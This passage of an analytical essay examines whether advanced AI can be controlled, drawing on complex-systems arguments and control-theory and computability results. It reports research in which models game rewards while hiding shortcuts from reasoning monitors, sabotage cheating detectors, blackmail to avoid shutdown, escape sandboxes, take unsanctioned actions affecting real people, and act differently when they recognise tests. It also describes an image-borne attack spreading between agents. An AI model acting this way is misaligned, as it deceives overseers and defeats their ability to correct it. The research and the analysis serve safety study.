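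So nobody can control a much faster system by approving its decisions one at a time. A slow controller has to set limits in advance, choose the few decisions that must wait for approval, and use something equally fast to enforce the limits on the rest. The Chicago exchange used Stop Logic for this kind of fast enforcement in the flash crash.

Aguirre draws a stronger conclusion, that people could not meaningfully control a superintelligence, meaning they could not meet five conditions ranging from comprehensibility to emergency shutdown. The story's support for this conclusion depends partly on its assumptions. *Control Inversion* lists "goal divergence" among the story's ingredients, alongside the difference in speed and the limits on how much information the chief executive can take in. Staff whose goals differ from the chief executive's are likely to escape control, but whether an AI's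 goals would differ from people's is disputed. In Clark's version, the staff mean well and still take authority for themselves. Speed gives them a reason to do so, since they wait 50 hours for every hour the chief executive hesitates, but it does not force them to, and they could keep a rule that certain decisions wait.

The directors of real companies see very little of what they oversee. Ten directors who each spend 250 hours a year on a company with 50,000 employees work 2,500 hours in total, while the staff work about 90 million. Directors think as fast as the staff, but most decisions never reach them. They still choose the chief executive, approve large purchases and can sell a division. Their control is partial and sometimes fails badly, as at Enron, whose directors approved many of the arrangements that ruined it in 2001. Directors' control works as well as it does because auditors,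 courts and rival managers operate at the same speed as the staff, and not all of them answer to the staff.

With a superintelligence, those auditors would probably have to be AI systems too, and Aguirre doubts that this would work. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* (2025), from Aguirre's earlier essay Keep the Future Human, makes two comparisons. In the first, everyone else in the company works a hundred times as fast as the chief executive. In the second, a fern tries to control General Motors. The fern charms a six-year-old, who writes instructions for a slightly older child, who does the same, and so on up to the head of the company. Aguirre argues that General Motors would do what the fern wants only to the extent that its managers and shareholders happened to care about ferns and children. This is a reasonable warning against plans in which each AI aligns a more capable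 successor, but it assumes that nobody at any stage can check whether the next one is following the instructions.

The same essay argues that the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", because people cannot control what they cannot understand or predict, and anyone who could predict a superintelligence would be one. Aguirre concedes that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. The argument also sets a higher standard for control than companies meet, since directors cannot predict most of what their employees will do next week. A gap in understanding could still prevent control, even with a willing AI and a patient overseer. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly even if it wanted to obey.

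The chief executive in the story also cannot slow the company down, whereas people can switch off the computers that run AI, at least for now. Keep the Future Human itself proposes legal and hardware limits on AI's computing power, partly to stop it from operating too quickly. With such limits, the difference in speed would depend on policy. But a company that slowed its AI would lose business to rivals that did not, so the limits would have to bind every company, and the firms that profited most from speed would have the most money to spend opposing them.

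## AI models and groups of AI agents

A large language model is made up of artificial neurons, which only do arithmetic, unlike the people in a company, who have aims of their own and can refuse an order. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the sum. A large model has billions of weights. To train it, developers give it text to predict or tasks to attempt, score the output, and use a computer to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score.

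Whether this makes the model a complex adaptive system depends partly on whether it is still being trained. During training, the weights change in response to one another, because the best value for one depends on the values of the rest. Developers usually freeze the weights before release, and after that the model can adapt only within a conversation or through notes it keeps. But users look for ways around its safeguards, and developers train the next version to resist those methods, so the people and the series of models keep adapting to each other.

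### Steinhardt's argument

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that neural networks are complex adaptive systems, like markets, ecosystems and traffic. He objected to the habit of treating AI safety as ordinary engineering, where designers rely on dependable parts, separate modules and backups. His definition is close to Holland's but adds that the system's components "co-evolve over time". In a neural network, those components are the weights and layers.

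He reasons from this that such systems will be hard to control. Emergence means that nobody can trace a failure to a single component or easily predict how behaviour will change as the system develops. The components also keep reacting to one another through feedback loops, so the system may absorb an attempt to change it or respond disproportionately. Backups can make control even harder. If a city closes one street, traffic moves to the next, and something similar happens inside neural networks. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues disabled the parts of a small language model that choose the right name to finish a sentence, and other parts took over the job.

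Steinhardt claims that complex systems develop goals that nobody gave them. An ant colony finds food and defends its nest, although each ant follows simple rules. Managers launch products to win promotion and then abandon them, regardless of the company's stated purpose. He thinks many different systems share two goals, self-preservation and growth. He also suggests that during parts of the pandemic, society behaved as if it were trying to keep the virus's reproduction number (how many people each infected person infects) close to 1, because people relaxed when cases fell and took more care when they rose.

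The pandemic example is a negative feedback loop, like the one that settles traffic on a widened road, and it can weaken a policy without anyone intending that result. A system that makes plans to preserve itself is quite different, because it can look for ways to defeat the policy. The fact that complex systems often contain negative feedback loops is little evidence about whether AI will make such plans.

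His safety measures follow from the comparison, and several are unusual in engineering:

- Avoid gradual rewards for bad behaviour. A low dose of antibiotics lets the hardiest bacteria survive and evolve resistance. In the same way, a model that trains first under careless overseers might learn small deceptions and refine them as the oversight improves, so developers should start with the best oversight they have.
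- Do not build some systems at all, as biologists avoid making certain viruses.
- Use a variety of models, so that others can check one that acquires bad aims. Steinhardt concedes that a mixture of goals could also make the group as a whole behave worse.
- Avoid positive feedback loops, especially those in which AI rapidly improves itself.
- Start with a small safe system and enlarge it, training it early to accept shutdown and leaving the use of tools until late.
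- Train models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point.

### Whether neurons can adapt

Steinhardt himself raised the objection that neurons, unlike drivers, animals and firms, do not adapt on their own account. His first answer is that groups of neurons might. He compares this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which part of a person's brain produces a compulsion along with reasons for giving in to it, and the person may resist treatment. His second answer is that a deployed model interacts with users and firms, which do adapt. For example, if writing assistants make one style easier than others, that style could become dominant, and later models would learn from text written in it.

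The first answer is speculative. Steinhardt accepted that resistance to change and goals of this kind were "not yet commonplace" in neural networks, though he expected them to arise. The second answer is sound, but it shifts the argument from the model to the people and companies around it, as Paz does with regulation.

Another difference is that drivers on a crowded road pursue separate interests, and nobody chooses a goal for all of them, while training adjusts every weight in a model to improve one score, which the developer chooses. The weights have no competing interests that would make some of them resist a change. The trouble comes from the gap between the score and what the developer meant by it, so Goodhart's law is a closer guide than traffic.

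### Objections to the argument

A reader on LessWrong, an internet forum where many AI safety researchers post, replied that Steinhardt's thesis is partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand. Steinhardt's definition mostly avoids this problem because it is based on interaction and adaptation, not difficulty, so a system could satisfy it and still be easy to control. Mallards are a plausible example, since American officials have set sensible hunting rules for them for decades. But Steinhardt chose his examples to illustrate difficulty, so they cannot test his thesis.

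The same reader complained that the examples mostly stop after one attempt, when people who fail to control a system usually learn something and try again, as the rangers did on Macquarie Island. This objection is a good one wherever people can see the first failure and survive it. A commenter on a related essay doubted that AI meets that condition, since an AI that disempowered humanity would leave nobody to make a second attempt.

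The reader also thought Steinhardt dismissed modularity too quickly. Steinhardt pointed out that the branches of the US government have extended their powers despite the constitutional separation between them, but he did not ask how much more would have gone wrong without it. Separation helped in the 2003 blackout, when New England kept its electricity because relays cut it off from neighbouring grids. Researchers have also made some progress towards modular AI, which Steinhardt thought almost impossible. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to particular modules, which developers can then switch on or off. However, a habit of deceiving people may be harder to confine to a module than facts about pathogens.

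Many of Steinhardt's examples came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released that year. The reader took this as evidence that such models are easy to control, which is fair when it comes to writing essays.

### Scaling up safe systems

The advice to start small comes from John Gall, a doctor who published a book of half-serious laws about systems in 1975. One law is that a complex system that works has always evolved from a simple system that worked. Another is that a large system made by enlarging a small one does not behave like the small one. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside applied both laws to AI in 2022, and the textbook of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, includes both. The textbook's section *Complex Systems for AI Safety* warns that unexpected behaviour can "switch on" as a system grows, but still rates enlarging a safe system as more likely to succeed than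 building a large one from scratch.

The two laws are compatible because the better of two methods can still fail. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of staying safe each time developers enlarge it, its chance of staying safe through ten enlargements is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Those are poor odds, even if no other method offers better ones. The risk matters much less if developers can detect and repair each failure before enlarging the model again.

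Developers rely on the first law but worry about the second. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), experience with earlier models suggests that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones, but the report lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". By the start of September, the company had raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In one such test, run by the UK AI Security Institute that summer, a model called Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

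Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but he was still very worried about later ones.

Developers usually train a new model with a similar recipe rather than enlarge a finished one, so they need to know whether a safety method that works on a small model also works on a larger one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this with AI agents as researchers. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and used safety benchmarks to improve the method. The best methods reduced all ten failures studied, including deception and flattery. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used and on models up to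 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced weaker methods.

A factor of 4.7 is encouraging but modest. Anthropic also notes that nobody tested whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks, which most commercial models go through.

### Adaptation to training pressure

A clear recent case of a model adapting to pressure came from an accident at Google. AI models sometimes take shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task, such as editing a test so that faulty code passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of these shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly based partly on this written reasoning.

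*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run that was not part of any product. By the end of the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions had risen by 26 per cent, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning had fallen by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

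In a similar run where the scoring could not take the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. OpenAI researchers had found the same effect in a deliberate experiment in 2025. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

*Complex Systems for AI Safety* describes a human parallel. Around 1900 Argentina taxed bachelors but excused any man who could prove that a woman had turned him down. Bachelors paid women to say that they had, so the tax led to more refusals rather than more marriages. The bachelors acted deliberately, but the model may have had no intention. Training strengthened whatever scored well, and the model scored better when it took a shortcut without mentioning it. Steinhardt's warning about gradual rewards fits the model's case well, and it does not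 assume that the model has a goal of self-preservation.

Training on a narrow task can also change behaviour far outside it. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same. The model had apparently learned something about the character of whoever writes such code, as well as how to write it.

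That November, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar spread in more realistic training. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations fixed its behaviour in chat but not when it acted as an agent.

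Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, presumably because training no longer linked cheating with being an AI that breaks rules. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse the effect Betley's group had discovered. It was easy to damage these models by accident, and fairly easy to repair them once somebody noticed.

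### Evidence of successful steering

If bad behaviour can spread from narrow training, good behaviour might too. *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), examined this using fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 used such means in 22 per cent of the tests.

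They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, but this only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the responses so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1 per cent. But training on dilemmas so close to the test did not improve the model's results in broader audits. Such training could therefore make a model look safer on that one test when little else had changed.

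Kutasov and colleagues then tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and the model gives advice. These looked much less like the test, because the model had no temptation of its own to resist. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material did as well as 85 million tokens of the near-copies, and the model trained on it also did best in the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent when Claude did not revise each answer against its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave.

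The results also suggest that the model misbehaved because most of its earlier safety training consisted of chat, so when it had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned about AI from ordinary text, including science fiction. The researchers wrote new stories about AIs that behave well and trained a model on these and on documents about the constitution. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through later training on other tasks, a possibility that Chen and colleagues had left open.

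*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) starts from a similar diagnosis but is much more pessimistic. It argues that language models learn all the ways people deal with each other, including threats and extortion, and that later training makes some of these less prominent without removing them. Sornette, Lera and Wu expect the suppressed strategies to return under enough pressure, much as people who know better lose self-control under stress. They do not test this with an experiment. The stories partly answer their argument, because they changed what the model expected an AI to do instead of forbidding one act, but with a blackmail rate of 19 per cent, their view could still be right.

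Not all of Anthropic's own researchers are confident either. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is more consistent with the May study than it seems, because Kutasov's group also found that the obvious training failed to generalise, and discovered what worked by trying many versions. Developers can evidently steer models by trial and error, but they cannot yet predict which training will generalise.

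A larger change occurred between two released models, Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. In November 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the newer model was less inclined to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off environment where developers let a model run programs safely. Help Net Security gave figures that month in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox and given the models a range of tasks inside it. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent.

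This behaviour fell more than twelvefold, even though the newer model is more capable. But the model may behave better when it recognises a test. In separate audits, Anthropic's reviewers examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 and judged that in 43 per cent of cases it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that monitoring is getting harder in general.

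### Groups of agents

A group of AI agents is a complex adaptive system, whatever one concludes about the neurons inside a model, because each agent reads what the others write and changes what it does next. In 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues sorted the ways such groups can fail. Agents with the same goal may get in each other's way, agents with different goals may fight, and agents may cooperate when people don't want them to, as learning programs did in the simulated share market.

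A group can acquire a bias that its members lack. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each round, two agents paired at random each chose a name from a list and earned points if they matched. The agents remembered their own recent rounds but did not know that they belonged to a larger group. The groups still settled on a single name. Some names won far more often than chance would explain, even where a single agent with no memory showed no preference between them. A small group of agents that always chose a different name could sometimes get the rest to adopt it. Testing the agents separately would not have revealed the bias or shown that a small group could change the shared name.

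In 2024 Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave five agents a shared lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decided how much to catch and then discussed it, and the remaining fish doubled, up to the 100-tonne limit. If each agent took 10 tonnes from a full lake, 50 would remain and the lake would refill. If each took 15, only 25 would remain and the stock would recover to just 50, too little for another catch of 75. The researchers tested fifteen models, and even the best kept the stock alive for the full year in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Groups overfished more when they could not talk, and did better when the instructions asked each agent to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Those models are now old, and current ones would probably manage the arithmetic better, but the added instruction helped without a more capable model.

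The way people organise agents also affects how well they perform. In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. The team's errors grew to 17.2 times those of a single agent when agents worked independently and nobody checked their results, and to 4.4 times when one agent coordinated the others. Coordination improved results by about 81 per cent on financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, but every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on tasks where each step depended on the last. People can therefore influence a team's performance by choosing its structure, without understanding what happens inside any agent, though no single structure suits every task.

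Messages can also spread through a group like a disease. Xiangming Gu, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could alter one image to make an agent that stored it behave harmfully and pass it on to others. In simulations with up to a million agents, the image reached almost all of them. If each infected agent infects one new agent per round, the number infected doubles every round, growing from one to more than a million in 20 rounds.

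Suppose a safeguard then cleans some of the infected agents after each round. If it cleans 40 per cent, the infection still grows, because doubling and then keeping 60 per cent multiplies the number by 1.2. If it cleans 60 per cent, the number shrinks by a fifth each round and the infection dies out. As with sterile screwworm flies, a measure that fails just below the threshold would succeed if it were slightly stronger. The safeguard can miss some infected agents, but it has to work as fast as the agents communicate.

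Steinhardt's proposal to use a variety of models would help here if an attack that fooled one model usually failed against the others. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of attacks get past both. If the second monitor misses half of the attacks that the first misses, 5 per cent get past both. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of hundreds of language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A company that buys its agents from one supplier and its monitors from another may therefore get less protection than it expects.

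## Theorems said to show that AI cannot be controlled

Tests on today's models can show whether a safeguard worked, but not what is possible for every AI system that could be built, so some researchers have turned to mathematics. The best known is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Others still make similar claims, as in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). The theorems they rely on are mostly decades old and well established, and the dispute is over what those theorems imply for AI.

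### Yampolskiy's case

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) complains that safety researchers assume people can control highly capable machines, though nobody has proved it. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem is known to be unsolvable before committing resources to it. The paper concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving its own code. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses.

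In the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!":

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Implicit control: the car stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Aligned control: the car infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
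- Delegated control: the car does not wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy argues that none of these gives people both safety and control. Explicit control is dangerous, as the motorway example shows, and impossible to achieve completely, because an AI ordered to "Disobey!" breaks the order whether it obeys or disobeys. Under delegated control, the AI makes the decisions instead of people. Implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

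The paradox of the order "Disobey!" proves that no machine can carry out every order people can put into words, but neither can a soldier or a waiter. A car that rejects this order as meaningless can still stop whenever its passenger asks. The trade-off between safety and control is more plausible, but Yampolskiy illustrates it with a sketch of two curves and does not derive it.

The rest of the case is a survey of impossibility results from control theory, computer science, economics and other fields. Yampolskiy argues that AI cannot be controlled because controlling it would require solving several problems that are known to be unsolvable. This follows only if controlling AI requires a complete solution to each of those problems. Programmers often prove that a particular program will finish running, even though no procedure can determine this for every possible program.

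*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, reconstructs an argument from an interview in which Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more while modifying itself, and nobody has kept complex software bug-free for that long. The laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion machines, but nobody has found a similar law for software. The comparison also assumes that every bug is fatal. If several independent safeguards protect people, a disaster requires several bugs at once.

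### Kalman's test of controllability

In control theory, a system is controllable if its inputs can drive it from any state to any other in a finite time. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, explain the usual test, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in the 1960s. It applies to linear systems, where doubling every cause doubles every effect. Let x be the list of the system's variables and u the controller's input, and suppose that at each step:

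next x = Ax + Bu

The matrix A describes how the system changes without input, and B describes the immediate effect of the input. AB is the effect of the same input one step later. A system with n variables is controllable if the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, which means its columns span n independent directions. With two variables and one input, B and AB must not lie along the same line.

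A trolley on a track passes the test. Its variables are position and speed. Each second, its position changes by its speed, and its speed changes by the size of the push. A push of 1 immediately changes position by 0 and speed by 1, so B is (0, 1). A second later, it has changed both by 1, so AB is (1, 1). These directions differ, so two pushes can produce any position and speed. For example, a push of 10 followed a second later by a pull of 10 moves the trolley 10 metres and leaves it at rest.

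Two identical rooms heated from a single dial fail the test. If each room's temperature is measured in degrees above the outdoors, and each hour a room keeps half its warmth and gains whatever the dial adds, then B is (1, 1) and AB is (0.5, 0.5), which point in the same direction. If the rooms start equally warm, the dial can never make one warmer than the other, but it can still bring both to any common temperature. Liu and Barabási make the same point about a small network that fails the test but that an operator can still steer anywhere within a plane.

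Passing the test doesn't show how much effort control takes. Suppose the second room has slightly better insulation and keeps 51 per cent of its warmth. AB is now (0.5, 0.51), so the rooms pass. But to bring them from outdoor temperature to 15 and 20 degrees in two hours, the dial would have to add 500 degrees in the first hour and remove 235 in the second. A house with a separate radiator in each room gets the same result on Kalman's test. *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2013) therefore considers measures of controllability that give more than a yes or no.

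The difference matters most in large networks. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) found that a few inputs are often enough for full control in theory, but that the energy required is often "unbearable". In models that Liu and Barabási describe, the worst-case energy grows roughly as e^(N/D), where N is the number of components and D is the number that operators control directly. For 100 components, this factor is about 22,000 if operators control 10 of them directly and about 150 if they control 20.

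Targeting fewer components also takes much less energy. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) found that the energy required falls exponentially as the number of targeted components falls, and *Controlling network dynamics* (2020) cites savings of several orders of magnitude. Partial control can therefore be practical in a network where full control would take far too much energy.

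Nobody has shown that an advanced AI system would fail Kalman's test. The test applies to linear systems, neural networks are nonlinear, and Liu and Barabási doubt that anyone will find an equally general test for nonlinear systems. Even if an AI system were proven to fail, that would mean only that people could not bring it to every possible state, and safety depends more on whether they can keep it out of dangerous states.

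### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control in machines and animals, published the law of requisite variety in 1956. Suppose, for example, that the weather can push a house's temperature away from its target by any whole number of degrees from −4 to +4, which makes nine possible disturbances. The heating system has three responses: warm the house by 3 degrees, cool it by 3 degrees, or do nothing. If it always chooses the best response, the house ends up one degree too cold, exactly right, or one degree too warm.

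No strategy can reduce these three outcomes to two. For any one response, different disturbances lead to different temperatures, so each response can bring at most one disturbance to a given temperature. With three responses, at most three disturbances can end at the same temperature, so nine disturbances produce at least three temperatures. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

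The house would need nine responses to hold the temperature at exactly the target. But three are enough if the residents don't mind being one degree too warm or too cold. The law limits how precisely a regulator can hit a target, and people can often choose a less precise target.

Applied to AI, Ashby's law raises the worry that a large system could create new kinds of problem faster than people could find a response to each. But Ashby's calculation assumes that the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes. Switching off a computer, by contrast, leaves it off whether the cause was a bug, a virus or a bad instruction. In the flash crash, one five-second pause was a suitable response to any chain of orders large enough to trigger the pause. Such a response can deal with countless disturbances, as long as people can accept the outcome. The law is a more serious obstacle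 when people depend on an AI system and need to correct it while it keeps working.

Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby's observation that a regulator can never be perfect if it responds only to errors. If it removed all error, it would have no information about what to correct. Power stations, for example, respond to a shortage only after the frequency has fallen. But the error they need is usually tiny, such as 0.025 hertz on a 50-hertz grid.

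### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If that is right, people would need a model of a superintelligence to control it, which might be beyond any human mind. But the passage Yampolskiy quotes covers only a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple".

Conant and Ashby considered regulators that observe a system's state and choose a response, and called a regulator successful if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest successful regulator always gives the same response to the same state. In the theorem, "model" means only this. A thermostat that heats the house below 20 degrees and stops above it meets this definition, though it contains no information about walls or weather. If switching the system off were the best response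 to every state, a switch fixed in the off position would also count as a model.

The researcher John Wentworth made this objection in 2021 and proved a stronger version of the theorem. In his version, the regulator has to store information about the system before it knows which task it will face, and the best regulator then does need something like a real model. This is closer to the position of people preparing to oversee an AI in situations they cannot foresee. Still, both versions describe the best possible regulator, and people often manage with much less. For years, American officials set sensible duck hunting rules using four competing models of the mallard population, at least three of which had to be wrong in some respect.

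### The undecidability of containment

The result most directly about AI comes from computability theory, the study of what any computer can work out. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, define a superintelligence as a program that can run any other program and takes input as complex as the state of the world. To contain it, people would need a method that stops the program whenever it would harm humans and lets it run whenever it would not. The proof that no such method exists has four steps:

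1. Suppose a checker can always tell correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that runs T in isolation and then harms people if T finishes.
3. The new program does harm only if T finishes, so the checker's answer reveals whether T finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

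A related result, Rice's theorem, extends the conclusion to every non-trivial question about what programs do, including whether they are aligned with human wishes. (A question is trivial if the answer is the same for all programs.)

The proof applies to a checker that must never make a mistake in either direction. A more cautious checker could answer "safe" only when it could prove that a program was safe, and block everything else. Turing's result does not rule out such a checker, though it would block some harmless programs. The proof also concerns checking all programs, and many individual programs are easy to check.

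Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver puzzle to illustrate how hard such questions can be. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify one. In 2016 mathematicians had not settled the puzzle even for programs with five internal states, because nobody could prove that about 40 of them would run forever. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Although the general problem is still undecidable, the proof resolved the roughly 40 cases that had looked intractable.

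The main reply is that developers do not have to accept arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI from parts proven safe and combining them only in ways that preserve that safety. The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), connects this with a similar proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro.

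An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, so it always finishes, and in principle someone could test it on every possible input. In practice this is impossible, because even a 300-bit input, about 38 characters of text, has 2³⁰⁰ possible values, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a second program, the judge, which checks each output and replaces any it rejects with one known to be acceptable. The combined system can then never produce an output that the judge rejects.

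The guarantee is weaker for AI agents. An agent that runs a model repeatedly in a loop may never finish, so Melo and colleagues propose forcing it to stop after a fixed number of steps. They concede that stopping does not make an AI aligned and only makes it possible, in principle, to determine whether it is. The scheme also depends on a program that can detect harm. Programs can check some kinds of output, as when a proof checker verifies a mathematical proof however the AI found it, but nobody has written one that can determine whether a business plan or a new drug will hurt people.

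Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected such restrictions, arguing that an AI would need unrestricted programs and access to the world to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They do not prove this claim about which kinds of AI would be useful. An AI that only proposed drugs, for instance, would leave people time to test them.

Newer results concern the methods that developers use. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) examines training that makes harmful outputs less likely but never impossible, along with filters that have limited computing power. Suppose training reduces the chance of a harmful answer from one in a thousand to one in a million. For a service that gives a billion answers a day, this cuts the number of harmful ones from about a million a day to about 1,000, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be none.

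### Controlling chaos without long-range prediction

Arguments from undecidability often broaden into the claim that people cannot control what they cannot predict. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Kurt Gödel and Turing to argue that any AI powerful enough for general intelligence will be irreducible and unpredictable. "Irreducible" roughly means that nobody can find out what the system will do faster than by running it. Even if this is true, people might still be able to control such a system. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control chaotic systems, whose long-run behaviour is unpredictable.

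Their method works on a simple model of an insect population called the logistic map. Let x be this year's population as a share of the largest possible, and let r be a growth rate. Next year's population is:

r × x × (1 − x)

With r = 3.9 the population is chaotic. If ecologists mismeasure it by one millionth, their forecast is worthless after about thirty years. The population would stay the same from year to year at one level, x = 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.744. But any small deviation from that level nearly doubles each year and alternates between above and below it. A population that starts at 0.754 falls to 0.724, rises to 0.779, and three years later is at 0.47.

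Suppose the ecologists can change r slightly, perhaps by adding or removing food. If the population is 0.01 above the target and they do nothing, it will be about 0.019 below the target next year. Raising r by 0.1 for one year adds about 0.1 × 0.744 × 0.256 = 0.019, which cancels the deviation almost exactly. The next year the population is within 0.001 of the target, and changing r by about 0.01 is enough to correct it. The ecologists can keep the population near the target indefinitely, although they could not have forecast it thirty years ahead.

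They have to wait until the population comes close to 0.744 by itself, which a chaotic population eventually does. In one example from Liu and Barabási, which uses another chaotic formula, the system took 86 steps to come close enough to its target. After that, changes of less than 1 per cent in one setting kept it there. Chaotic systems pass near many such patterns, so the controller can choose which one to target. Experimenters have used the method on lasers, electronic circuits and chemical reactions. They do not need to know the underlying equations, because they can estimate the necessary corrections from observation.

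The method has three requirements that might not hold for an advanced AI. First, the controller needs accurate measurements. If the ecologists misjudge the population by 0.01, their correction creates an error as large as the one it was supposed to remove. Second, the controller must act quickly, because each year of delay nearly doubles the deviation, and after a few years a small change in r can no longer correct it. Third, the system must not work against the controller. The insects do not change their behaviour because someone is adjusting r, but an AI that detected the corrections might learn to avoid or exploit them.

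### Ellen's argument from evolution

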